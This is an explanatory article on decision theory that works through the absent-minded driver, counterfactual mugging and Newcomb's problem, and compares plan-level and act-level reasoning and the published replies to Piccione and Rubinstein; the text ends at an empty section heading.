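# Counterfactual Mugging and the Absent-Minded Driver

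## Choosing an act and choosing a policy

The absent-minded driver and counterfactual mugging are problems in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. Both depend on the difference between choosing the best act now and following the best plan made beforehand.

The absent-minded driver comes from an economics paper, *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The second exit of the highway leads home (a payoff of 4), the first leads into a disastrous area (0), and beyond both there is only a motel (1). The exits look alike, and at either one he will not remember whether he has already passed an exit. If he must choose the same act at every exit, his best plan is to drive past both and sleep at the motel. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks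 it may well be the second, and turning off looks better than following the plan.

Vladimir Nesov posed the other problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the web forum LessWrong. Omega, an honest being that can work out what people would do in situations that never arise, has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, an agent who would pay can expect to gain $4,950 on average, but once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses the agent $100.

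In both problems, the best plan seems to stop being best when the time comes to carry it out. People usually change their plans because they have learned something or have come to want something else, but neither the driver nor the person facing Omega wants anything new. The driver has not learned anything in the ordinary sense either, since he knew in the bar that he would come to an exit. The person facing Omega has learned how the coin fell, but a plan made before the toss would already have covered that case.

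### Trees, information sets and policies

In most problems no such conflict arises, and the reason is easiest to see on a decision tree, a diagram that branches from a single starting point to show everything that can happen, in order. At some points the agent picks the branch. At others chance picks it, with known probabilities, in what is called a chance move. A sequence of moves from the start is a history, and each complete history has a payoff, a number for how good that ending is for the agent.

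The agent may not know exactly where it is in the tree. An information set is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart when it is at one of them. The same acts must be available at every point in the group, because otherwise the agent could work out where it was from its options, as Osborne and Rubinstein explain in *Extensive Games with Imperfect Information*, a chapter of *A Course in Game Theory* (1994). For example, if the driver could stop in a lay-by only at the second exit, he would know when he had reached it.

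A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, gives the agent one instruction for each information set, meaning each situation it can distinguish. A pure policy prescribes a definite act at each information set. A randomised policy may instead prescribe probabilities, such as a one-in-three chance of turning off, and the agent randomises again on every visit. This differs from tossing a coin once at the outset to choose between two pure policies. The expected payoff of a single toss is an average of the two policies' expected payoffs, so it can never exceed that of the better one.

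The expected payoff of a policy is the sum of the payoffs of all complete histories, each multiplied by its probability under the policy. The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected payoff, calculated before the problem starts. Once the problem starts, the agent makes observations and can update, which means replacing its prior probabilities with probabilities conditional on those observations.

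### Planning and acting with a raincoat

A woman must decide whether to take a raincoat to work. Taking the coat is worth 5 if it rains and −2 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home is worth −10 if it rains and 4 if it stays dry. These payoffs come from de Neufville's MIT lecture *Decision Analysis Basics*. She will hear a forecast before she leaves. The probability is 0.3 that the forecast is wet and it rains, 0.1 that the forecast is wet and it stays dry, 0.1 that the forecast is dry and it rains, and 0.5 that the forecast is dry and it stays dry.

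She has two situations to plan for and two acts in each, so there are four pure policies.

| Policy | Expected payoff before the forecast |
|---|---|
| Coat whatever the forecast | 0.8 |
| No coat whatever the forecast | −1.6 |
| Coat only on a wet forecast | 2.3 |
| Coat only on a dry forecast | −3.1 |

The winning figure is 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−10) + 0.5 × 4 = 2.3.

Suppose instead that she makes no plan and waits for the forecast. If the forecast is wet, she updates her probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Taking the coat is then worth 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × (−2) = 3.25, and going without is worth −6.5. If the forecast is dry, the probability of rain falls to one in six, so taking the coat is worth about −0.83 and going without about 1.67. She therefore takes the coat on a wet forecast and leaves it on a dry one, as she would under the best policy.

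Planning ahead and updating on the forecast would favor the same act even if the numbers were different. The planning sum has a wet-forecast part and a dry-forecast part, and her instruction for wet forecasts affects only the first. Updating on a wet forecast drops the second part and divides the first by 0.4. Because 0.4 is a positive constant, dividing by it doesn't change which act has the highest value.

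Piccione and Rubinstein call a policy time consistent if, at every information set the agent reaches by following it, no other policy for the rest of the problem has a higher expected payoff. For an agent with perfect recall, a policy is optimal in advance if and only if it is time consistent, a general result that has long been known. Such an agent does equally well whether she settles everything in advance or makes each choice as it comes.

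### Perfect recall and absentmindedness

Perfect recall means that the agent never loses information it once had, including what it did. Piccione and Rubinstein define this formally using the agent's "experience" at a decision point, which is the ordered list of the information sets it has passed through and the acts it took at them, ending with its current information set. A problem has perfect recall if the agent has the same experience at any two points in the same information set.

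Ordinary forgetting is enough to break this condition, as the raincoat example shows. Suppose the woman hears the forecast at breakfast, while choosing between tea and coffee, and has forgotten both the forecast and her drink by the time she reaches the coat rack. (The example includes the drink only because experience, on this definition, is a list of points at which she had a choice.) She now needs a single instruction for the rack, and the best one is to take the coat, which yields 0.8, against −1.6 for leaving it. But at breakfast, after hearing a dry forecast, she would much prefer that her later self leave it. The best policy is no longer time consistent, and the timing of her decision now matters, because she would do better if she could fetch or refuse the coat at breakfast.

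Absentmindedness holds when two decision points on the same path lie in one information set, and the standard case is the driver's two exits. His experience is "an exit" at the first and "an exit, drove on, an exit" at the second. He cannot tell which of these is his, so he does not know whether he has already made a choice. Memory in the everyday sense need not be at fault. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver with a perfect mental picture of every intersection who still cannot infer that this one is the seventeenth. They also take from Isbell (1957) the case of an organisation with many agents in the field, all with the same interests, who must work from one simple set of instructions.

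Because the driver carries out the same instruction twice on one trip, his planning sum contains the probability of driving on squared, and does not split as the raincoat sum did. The repetition also makes randomising useful. Without absentmindedness, some pure policy always does at least as well as any randomised one, as Isbell proved and Piccione and Rubinstein prove again. But the driver gets home only if he drives on at the first exit and turns off at the second. No pure policy allows this, but if he tosses a coin at each exit he will sometimes get home.

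In counterfactual mugging the agent forgets nothing, and the planning sum fails to split for a different reason. In a standard tree each complete history has a fixed payoff, but in the mugging the payoff after heads depends on what the agent would have done after tails. The instruction for tails therefore also affects the heads part of the sum. Updating on tails removes the $10,000 from the calculation, even though the instruction for tails determines whether the agent receives it after heads.

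### Knowing the route but not one's place on it

If the driver is set on continuing at every exit, he knows his whole route, past both exits and on to the motel, but when he reaches an exit he does not know which one it is. Philosophers use the term "self-locating belief" for a belief about where one is, what time it is or which copy one is, as distinct from a belief about what the world is like.

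The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) gives examples showing that someone can know what the world is like without knowing who they are in it. John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but only now did he believe that he himself was making it. David Lewis imagined a more extreme case, in which two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is.

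Such beliefs complicate updating. When the woman with the raincoat heard a wet forecast, she could rule out every history with a dry one, but reaching an exit does not let the driver rule out any history, because every possible trip passes the first exit. He still has to divide his confidence between the first exit and the second, and the ordinary rule for conditioning on evidence does not by itself determine how.

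### Newcomb's problem and two theories of the best act

"The best act now" can mean at least two things, as Newcomb's problem shows. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

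Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act with the highest expected payoff conditional on choosing it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put the predictor's accuracy at 99%. The expected payoff is then 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 conditional on taking one box and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 conditional on taking both, so an EDT agent takes one box. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences. The box is already full or empty, and the agent's choice cannot change that. Whatever probability the agent gives to the box being full, taking both boxes leaves the agent exactly $1,000 better off, so a CDT agent takes both.

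A high payoff conditional on an act can be misleading, so the theory whose followers end up richer isn't necessarily the better one. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Under standard EDT, the agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Giving up does nothing for the agent's health, so under CDT the agent smokes.

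The best act and the best policy can also differ in Newcomb's problem. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer treat one-boxing as the ex ante optimal policy, but note that what a causal planner chooses depends on when it plans and how the predictor works. If the prediction is based on the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent planning at any later time still plans to take both boxes. Where planning can influence the prediction, defenders of CDT can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though the act of taking one box is irrational. This position is coherent, but it accepts the conflict between plan and act without removing it.

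EDT sometimes departs from the plan too. It follows the plan in Newcomb's problem, where the agent has not yet seen what the predictor did. In the mugging, the agent has already seen tails, and given tails, paying only loses the agent $100. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both refuse to pay in the one-off case.

In a policy-level, or updateless, theory, the agent picks the policy that is best by its prior probabilities and then follows it whatever it observes. The agent still takes a raincoat when the forecast is wet and leaves it at home when the forecast is dry, because that is its policy, but it does not reconsider the policy after seeing the forecast or the result of the coin flip.

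## The absent-minded driver: a plan that looks wrong at the exit

Piccione and Rubinstein first tell the story without letting the driver randomise. Turning off at every exit is worth 0 to him and driving past every exit is worth 1, so in the bar he plans to drive on.

Then he comes to an exit. His plan takes him past two exits on every trip, so he assigns a probability of 1/2 to being at each one. If he drives on, he ends up at the motel either way, for a payoff of 1. If he turns off, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, for an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so he now wants to leave the highway.

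His preferences have not changed, he was certain in the bar that he would reach an exit, and the problem contains no chance moves. The only change is that he has reached an exit, where his plan applies.

But the decision to turn off is unstable. If he notices that the same argument would have made him turn off at the first exit, he can infer that he hasn't passed it. He must then be at the first exit now, where turning off is disastrous, so he should drive on. But if his policy is to drive on, he could be at either exit, which makes turning off look better again. He wants to abandon either pure policy when he reaches an exit.

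### Tossing a coin at every exit

One might suspect that the trouble comes from giving the driver only two crude policies. Suppose instead that he can randomise at each exit, driving on with probability p. He then ends up in the disastrous area with probability 1 − p, at home with probability p(1 − p) and at the motel with probability p². His expected payoff, calculated in the bar, is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

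If he flips a fair coin at each exit, he expects 1.25, which is more than the 1 he gets from never turning off. His expected payoff is highest where its slope, 4 − 6p, is zero, which gives p = 2/3 and a payoff of 4/3. Under this policy he ends up in the disastrous area on a third of his trips, at home on two-ninths and at the motel on four-ninths.

Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, work out the optimum for other payoffs. Suppose the first exit pays a, the second pays b and driving past both pays c, with b the largest. The optimal probability of driving on at each exit is then p = (b − a)/(2(b − c)), or 1 if this fraction is 1 or more. If the disastrous area is worth a = 0 and the motel c = 1, the driver should risk the disastrous area only if home is worth more than twice as much as the motel.

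The driver also has to toss the coin again at each exit. If he tossed it once in the bar and followed the result all night, his expected payoff would be only 0.5, the average of the payoffs from the two pure policies.

Levati and colleagues give an everyday example of absentmindedness. Two of their mothers take a daily blood pressure pill and often cannot remember whether they have already taken it. Someone who always takes a pill when the question comes up may take two, and someone who never does takes none.

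### Why randomising helps only with absentmindedness

Piccione and Rubinstein give a short proof (their Proposition 1) of Isbell's result that an agent without absentmindedness never needs to randomise. If no path passes through an information set twice, and we hold fixed what the agent does everywhere else, the expected payoff is a constant plus a weighted average of fixed numbers, one for each act at that set, weighted by the acts' probabilities. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the agent loses nothing by always choosing the act with the largest number. Repeating this for each information set removes all the randomising without lowering the expected payoff.

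For example, if the woman with the raincoat hears a wet forecast and takes the coat with probability q, her expected payoff is 3.25q − 6.5(1 − q). This increases linearly with q, so it is highest at q = 1.

The driver's expected payoff contains p squared, so its graph is a curve. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) uses the general form of this fact, that the expected payoff is a polynomial in the policy's probabilities. One of those probabilities can be multiplied by itself, or by another from the same information set, only when there is absentmindedness. These products are what allow a randomized policy to have a higher expected payoff than every pure policy.

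They also describe a practical case in which a system recommends content on many people's phones but has no contact with the phones during the day. With a pure policy, the system would show everyone the same thing, so its operators would learn very little. If each phone randomises separately, the operators can compare the results.

Randomising does not always help when there is absentmindedness. It doesn't help the driver, for example, if home is worth less than 2. But for any tree with absentmindedness, Piccione and Rubinstein can choose payoffs that make randomising help. They find a route that requires two different acts in the same information set, then give it a payoff of 1 and every other route 0. No pure policy can follow that route, but any policy that gives every act some probability sometimes will.

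In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) build a version of the driver along these lines, in which the motorway has infinitely many identical exits and the driver succeeds only by turning off at the second. A driver with no memory who turns off at each exit with probability p succeeds with probability p(1 − p), so his one best policy is to toss a fair coin at every exit, which works a quarter of the time. Once he has passed the first exit, the fair coin is no longer the best policy, because turning off at the next exit would be certain to succeed. He can't act on this because he doesn't know that he has passed the first exit.

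### Counting visits to the exits

To reconsider his plan at an exit, the original driver needs a probability that this exit is the first. Piccione and Rubinstein obtain it by counting visits. Suppose he makes 300 trips, driving on with probability 2/3 at each exit. He comes to the first exit 300 times and to the second about 200 times. Of his 500 visits to an exit, 300 are to the first, so when he finds himself at an exit he gives probability 3/5 to its being the first. In general, he reaches the first exit once per trip and the second p times per trip on average, so the probability is

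1/(1 + p).

If he always drives on, this gives the 1/2 he used in the pure case.

The same rule works for any information set. The agent divides the probability of reaching each decision point by the sum of these probabilities over the whole set. Without absentmindedness, this is ordinary conditioning by Bayes's rule. With absentmindedness, the sum can exceed one, as it does for the driver (1 + 2/3), because the driver can reach both exits on the same trip. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore regard the resemblance to Bayes's rule as only notational. They also find halfing reasonable, a rule that keeps each whole trip's prior probability and divides it among the exits reached on that trip. The plan and the act conflict under halfing too.

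### Choosing again at the exit

The driver planned in the bar to drive on with probability 2/3. Now, at an exit, he asks which value of p would be best from here on, both at this exit and at the next one if there is a next one. If he is at the first exit, a policy p is worth 4p − 3p², just as in the bar. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. He keeps his belief in the first exit at 3/5, since nothing he decides now can change how he got here. His expected payoff is then

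0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

Keeping to the plan of driving on with probability 2/3 is worth 1.6, more than the 4/3 he expected in the bar, because he may already have passed the disastrous exit. But driving on with probability p = 1/3 has the highest value, 1.8, so he would like to switch to that policy. In the bar he would have valued it at only 1, the same as never turning off.

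The reason for the disagreement becomes clearer if the sum at the exit is multiplied by 5/3, which doesn't change where it peaks:

(4p − 3p²) + (2/3)(4 − 3p).

The part in the first brackets is the sum from the bar. The rest is there because he may already be at the second exit. It grows as p falls, so it always favours turning off more often. The 2/3 in front of it is the probability that he drove past the first exit under the old plan, and he keeps it fixed however low he sets the new p. He therefore counts the benefit of turning off more often at the second exit, but ignores that a driver who turns off more often reaches that exit less often. The driver can answer that this is right, because if he is at the second exit he has already reached it.

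If he were certain that he was at the first exit, the extra part would disappear and he would keep to his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein find this certainty unreasonable in someone who often drives past the first exit.

The new policy of driving on with probability 1/3 is not stable either. A driver who follows it makes three-quarters of his visits at the first exit. If he therefore assigns probability 3/4 to being there, he would prefer to drive on with probability 1/2. In general, if a driver's policy is to drive on with probability p and he sets his beliefs by counting visits, then when he reaches an exit he would prefer to drive on with probability (4 − 3p)/6.

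| Probability of driving on | Expected payoff in the bar | Belief that this is the first exit | Probability of driving on that he prefers at the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 5/4 | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| 4/9 | 32/27 | 9/13 | 4/9 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

He wants to keep his policy only when p = 4/9, so turning off with probability 5/9 is the only time-consistent policy, as Piccione and Rubinstein found. (One passage in their follow-up paper misprints 5/9 as the probability of continuing.) The policy's expected payoff is 32/27, or about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the best plan. A driver who follows it gets home on about 25% of trips, compared with 22% under the best plan, but he ends up in the disastrous area on 56% of trips instead of 33%.

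Under perfect recall, a policy is optimal exactly when it is time consistent. This equivalence therefore fails for the absent-minded driver, whose only optimal policy is different from his only time-consistent policy.

Time consistency is a demanding test, however. A driver applying it assumes that the p he picks now will also govern what he does at the next exit. Piccione and Rubinstein concede that this assumption would be naive if he knew he might change his mind again there.

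### Two principles in conflict

Piccione and Rubinstein trace the paradox to two principles that both seem hard to give up. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not reconsider it while carrying it out, unless their information or preferences have changed. The second is that a person should always maximise expected payoff given their current beliefs. The driver keeps to his plan if he follows the first principle and abandons it if he follows the second.

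In their follow-up, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein hold that the pure case shows the paradox at full strength. They argue that rationality concerns choice from a given set of alternatives, and they see no reason why that set must include randomising devices.

Another of their examples supports them, because the conflict still appears when randomising is allowed but doesn't help. A traveller comes to up to three junctions. The first two look alike, and at the third he cannot remember which way he turned at the second. Going left three times pays 1, going left, right, right pays 3, and every other route pays nothing. His best policy is to go left every time, and no randomised policy does as well. But when he reaches one of the first two junctions, he thinks it equally likely to be either. Going right from then on would pay 3 if it is the second junction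 and nothing if it is the first, so he expects 1.5 from switching and 1 from keeping to his plan.

The follow-up also uses the driver's problem to test a computer program that is meant to work out the rational policy for such problems. The driver runs the program at every exit, and after each run it prompts him to type Y or N. If he types Y, he carries out the result. If he types N, he erases the program and installs one that drives on with a stated probability q at this exit and any later one. If the program really computes the rational policy, it seems he should type Y whatever q is. But suppose it computes the best plan, p = 2/3, and he believes he would have typed Y at any earlier exit. Then typing Y is worth 1.6 and typing N is worth 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q², so he does better by typing N for every q between 0 and 2/3.

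A program that drives on with probability 4/9 is the only one the driver would never want to replace at an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein don't take this as proof that 4/9 is right, since they say it would be easy to devise another test that the program fails. One such test would be to offer him the same replacement in the bar, where he would gladly exchange 4/9 for 2/3.

They themselves call commitment to the ex ante optimal policy "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they say they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox and are still confused about it after reading the replies to their paper. These statements are compatible. A driver who can bind himself in the bar should bind himself to p = 2/3, because no other policy has a higher expected payoff there. But this doesn't settle what is wrong, if anything, with the reasoning of a driver who has not bound himself and is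 now at an exit.

One resolution they mention is to give up maximising expected payoff in cases like this. In Leonard Savage's theory of subjective probability, the standard basis for such calculations, a state of the world doesn't depend on what the agent does. But whether the driver is at the second exit does depend on what he does, since he gets there only by driving past the first. Binmore, in *A Note On Imperfect Recall*, suggests that the paradox is less telling when the probabilities can be read as objective frequencies. If the driver makes many trips, his probabilities can be read that way, and he could see from his own record that turning off more often reduces the share of his visits that are to the second exit. But a driver on a single trip still has to decide whether to hold his belief fixed while he chooses a new policy.

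*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) separates absentmindedness from the formal models of it and finds nothing contradictory in the phenomenon itself. Piccione and Rubinstein likewise attribute the problem to what the standard model leaves out. A decision tree with information sets does not specify when the driver decides, whether he can revise his policy on the road and then revise it again later, or whether he has a way to randomise. These details don't affect the best choice for an agent with perfect recall, but they do affect the driver's.

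In *More Absentmindedness*, Lipman (1997) thinks much of the debate went wrong by assuming there is one true way to model how an agent with imperfect recall sees its situation, and Piccione and Rubinstein agree. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that there is no paradox, since a driver at one exit can choose only what he does there, not what he does at the other.

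## What the driver controls at an exit

When the driver reconsiders at an exit, he could be deciding only whether to turn off there, or choosing a rule for that exit and any later one. He wanted to abandon his plan because he thought he was choosing a rule.

*Games and Economic Behavior* published the reply by Aumann and colleagues in 1997 alongside the original paper and several other replies, including Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), Battigalli's *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (1997), and papers by Joseph Halpern and Lipman. Piccione and Rubinstein sort the replies by whether the driver makes a plan before he sets out and whether, at one exit, he can control what he will do at a later one.

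| Reading | Plan made in the bar? | What he can change at an exit | Probability of driving on that he keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann and colleagues | Yes | His act at this exit | 2/3 |
| Gilboa | No | One agent's act at one exit | 2/3 |
| Battigalli | Yes | His act here, and his conduct in situations the plan never leads to | 2/3 |
| Halpern | Yes | The whole policy, but only at the first exit he reaches | 2/3 |
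| Lipman | Not specified | The policy for this exit and any later one | 4/9 |

Four of the five readings lead the driver back to his best plan, but for different reasons, and they can give different answers in other problems.

### Choosing for one exit only

Aumann and his co-authors start from two observations, which Piccione and Rubinstein quote. The driver can choose his action only at the exit where he is. But because the exits look alike, he knows he would reason the same way at both.

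These observations lead to a test called action-optimality. Suppose the driver expects to drive on with probability q at the other exit, whichever exit that is. He holds q fixed and asks what would be best at this one. A policy is action-optimal if a driver who expects to follow it at the other exit can do no better than to follow it at this one. He doesn't assume that a change here would cause the same change there, but the policy he ends up with must be the same at both.

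If he counts visits, he gives probability 1/(1 + q) to being at the first exit and q/(1 + q) to being at the second. Turning off pays 0 at the first and 4 at the second, so it is worth

4q/(1 + q).

If he drives on at the first exit, he comes to the second, where he expects 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. If he drives on at the second, he gets 1. Driving on is therefore worth

[(4 − 3q) + q]/(1 + q) = (4 − 2q)/(1 + q).

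The gain from driving on rather than turning off is (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). He should therefore drive on with certainty at this exit if q is below 2/3, and turn off with certainty if q is above 2/3. Neither choice matches the q he started from, so the only action-optimal policy is q = 2/3, where the gain is zero.

With q = 2/3, he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first exit. Turning off has an expected value of 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Driving on is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, so its expected value is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. The two values are equal, so he gains nothing by departing from the plan.

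He also has nothing to lose by changing his probability, which is a weakness of the test. Given q = 2/3 at the other exit, every probability of driving on at this one gives him an expected payoff of 8/5, including 0 and 1. The Arbital article *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* asks how he then gets from indifference to 2/3. He needs a further rule, which is to find a policy that would make all his options equally good if he had it, and then follow it. Game theorists are used to this feature of randomised equilibria, but it means that his payoffs at the exit can't be the reason for choosing 2/3 over other probabilities.

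The test also has no solution if the driver cannot randomise. Neither pure policy is action-optimal, because at an exit he would want to abandon whichever one he had chosen. Piccione and Rubinstein regard this case as the strongest form of the paradox, so action-optimality does not remove the paradox as they understand it.

### Why the best plan passes the test

Piccione and Rubinstein had already described the same test in their original paper, calling it the modified multiself approach. They credit discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson for helping to shape it. The ordinary multiself approach treats a person as a collection of selves, one for each information set, and each self chooses while taking the others' behaviour as given. The modified approach allows for a "twin-self" in the same information set, whose behaviour the present self also takes as given.

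Their Proposition 3 is that every ex ante optimal policy passes this test. For the driver, we can see why by imagining that he could set the two exits separately, driving on with probability p₁ at the first and p₂ at the second. His expected payoff, calculated in the bar, would be 4p₁ − 3p₁p₂. If both probabilities start at q, raising p₁ changes this payoff at a rate of 4 − 3q, and raising p₂ changes it at a rate of −3q. Because he can't tell the exits apart, he has to change both probabilities together, so the payoff changes at the sum of these rates, 4 − 6q.

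At an exit, the driver weighs the same two effects. Driving on gains him 4 − 3q at the first exit and loses him 3 at the second, which he reaches only q times as often. The weighted sum is again 4 − 6q. If the best plan uses a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the sum is zero at that probability and he is indifferent. If the best plan is always to drive on or always to turn off, he cannot expect to gain by doing the other.

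Proposition 3 depends on how the driver forms his beliefs. Under halfing, a driver following the best plan gives probability 2/3 to being at the first exit. Driving on is then worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 and turning off 4/3, so he would want to drive on for certain. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the best plan fails their test in this case.

The result also depends on the structure of information sets. Normally each decision point belongs to exactly one set, so if the driver at the second exit thinks he might be at the first, then at the first he must think he might be at the second. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver who breaks this rule because he recognises the first exit but cannot tell at the second which exit he is at. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops the rule and constructs a case in which a planning-optimal policy is not action-optimal. He also shows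 that an agent with more information may do worse.

### A bad plan can pass too

The converse of Proposition 3 is false. Suppose that turning off at the first exit is worth 1, turning off at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. In the bar, a policy of driving on with probability p is worth

(1 − p) + 2p².

Always driving on is clearly the best plan, since it guarantees 2. Always turning off is worth 1.

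Suppose the driver is at an exit and expects to drive on with probability q at the other one. If this is the first exit, driving on gains him 2q − 1 over exiting. If it is the second, driving on gains him 2. Weighting the second gain by q makes his expected gain proportional to 4q − 1.

If the driver's policy is always to turn off, then q = 0 and the total is −1. He is certain that he is at the first exit. If he drove on, he would expect to turn off at the second exit and get nothing, so he turns off now and gets 1. This policy passes the test, although it earns half as much as the best policy, which is always to drive on. The best policy also passes, since q = 1 and the total is 3. Driving on with probability 1/4 passes too, because he is then indifferent between turning off and driving on, but it is the worst policy, with an expected payoff of 0.875.

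The driver would need to change what he does at both exits, but he can consider only one at a time under the test. If he could choose a rule for both, he would see that driving past them is worth 2. Always driving on is the only time-consistent policy in this example. So the assumption that misled the original driver gives the right answer here, while action-optimality allows him to keep a poor plan.

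This failure can also occur without absentmindedness. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, the agent moves twice and forgets the first move before making the second. An inferior pair of moves passes the test because changing either one alone would not help.

Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that more than one policy can pass their test, and they answer that the driver coordinates his two choices in the bar. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), they argue that the decision that is best when planning is also best when acting, so one should do what one planned to do. On this view, the driver finds the best policy in the bar, and action-optimality only shows that he has no reason to depart from it at the exit. The test is less helpful to a driver who never made a plan or forgot it. In the example with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, he would have three action-optimal policies and could not use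 the test to choose between them.

### Treating the driver as two agents

Gilboa thinks the paradox arises when the problem is drawn as a tree. He argues that decision problems can and should be set out so that no information set contains two decision points on the same path. He says this requirement follows from classical decision theory, and that a problem that meets it does not produce the paradox.

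To meet it, he replaces the driver with two agents who have the same interests. Each is equally likely to be the one who acts at the first exit, and the other acts at the second exit if the car gets that far. Neither knows which exit is theirs. No agent acts twice on the same trip, so each can use ordinary conditioning to work out the probability of being at the first exit. If the other agent drives on with probability q, an agent has probability 1/2 of acting at the first exit and q/2 of acting at the second. Given that an agent is called to act, the probability of being at the first exit is therefore 1/(1 + q), the same figure the driver gets by counting visits.

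Each agent then faces the calculation already worked out for action-optimality, and the only equilibrium in which both behave alike is driving on with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, one agent always turns off and the other always drives on. The agent who turns off can't do better by driving on, because the other would drive past the second exit. The agent who drives on can't do better by turning off, because the other will turn off at the second exit and get them home. They get 0 if the agent who turns off goes first and 4 if the other does, for an average of 2, well above the 4/3 that the driver can expect.

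Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the original driver cannot achieve this payoff. He would need a way to tell which agent he was. If one exit had a red sign and the other a blue one, he could turn off at red and drive on at blue for an expected payoff of 2, even without knowing which colour came first. His exits have no such signs, so he cannot plan a different action for each exit, as the two agents can.

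They also object that Gilboa's language of agents rules out, by definition, a driver who controls what he does at a later exit. They doubt that anyone would think of the trip as involving two selves, equally likely to go first, who each take the other's behaviour as given.

More recent work gives Gilboa's reading a precise mathematical form. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* develops a theory of decision forests, in which chance selects one of several trees and the agents may learn about the selection as they go. Gilboa's version has two trees, in which the two agents move in opposite orders. A companion paper, *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (2024), uses it as an example of a fully specified decision problem on a forest. This shows that the two-agent version is well defined, but it doesn't address Piccione and Rubinstein's complaint that this version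 is a different problem from the driver's.

### Changing a plan without telling one's later self

Battigalli approaches the question with an example of ordinary forgetting. A woman can take a safe 3 or play a game of chance. If she plays, she receives 2 and then sees the result of a fair random draw, left or right. She can stop and keep the 2, or risk it by going on. If she goes on, she forgets the draw and must say which way it went. A correct answer leaves her with 5 if the draw was left and 6 if it was right, and a wrong answer leaves her with nothing.

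Her best plan is to play, to stop if the draw is left, and to go on and say "right" if the draw is right. Its expected payoff is (2 + 6)/2 = 4. But if the draw is left, she would like to go on and say "left", which would give her 5 instead of 2, so her plan is not time consistent by Piccione and Rubinstein's definition.

Battigalli asks how she could carry out this change. When she has to name the draw, she will have forgotten it, and she will have no sign that she departed from the plan. She will assume that she followed it, infer that the draw was right, and give the wrong answer. He therefore allows her to change her present act, but not her later acts in any situation that the original plan could also have led to. She may change her acts in situations that the plan rules out, because finding herself in one would show her that the plan had changed. He calls a plan that passes this test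 constrained time consistent.

Every optimal plan passes Battigalli's test, and with perfect recall only optimal plans do. With imperfect recall, some inferior plans also pass. One such plan is to play, then go on and say "left" if the draw is left, or stop if the draw is right. This plan is worth (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5. For the absent-minded driver, the test gives the same result as action-optimality, because every policy leads to an exit and all exits are in one information set.

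His argument is strongest when a later self can learn of a change only by remembering it. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that someone who cannot pass on information may still be able to pass on an order. They imagine an officer in the field who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can tell it whether to open fire. Similarly, a person might be unable to memorise a long report but able to remember what she decided after reading it. If the woman can remember "say left" after forgetting why, she can change her plan.

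Halpern gives the driver wider control but allows him to use it only once. Under his notion of "gt-consistency", a driver who reviews his policy believes that he is doing so at the first exit. From there, the best policy for the whole trip is the one he chose in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest one way to defend this belief. A driver who wants to change his plan might infer that he hasn't had the chance before, since he would already have changed it. But a driver who reviews his plan and decides to keep it, as Halpern's does, can't rule out the second exit this way. Halpern also proposes a richer model, in which one can state explicitly what an agent knows about the policy it is following.

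### Working out the plan again

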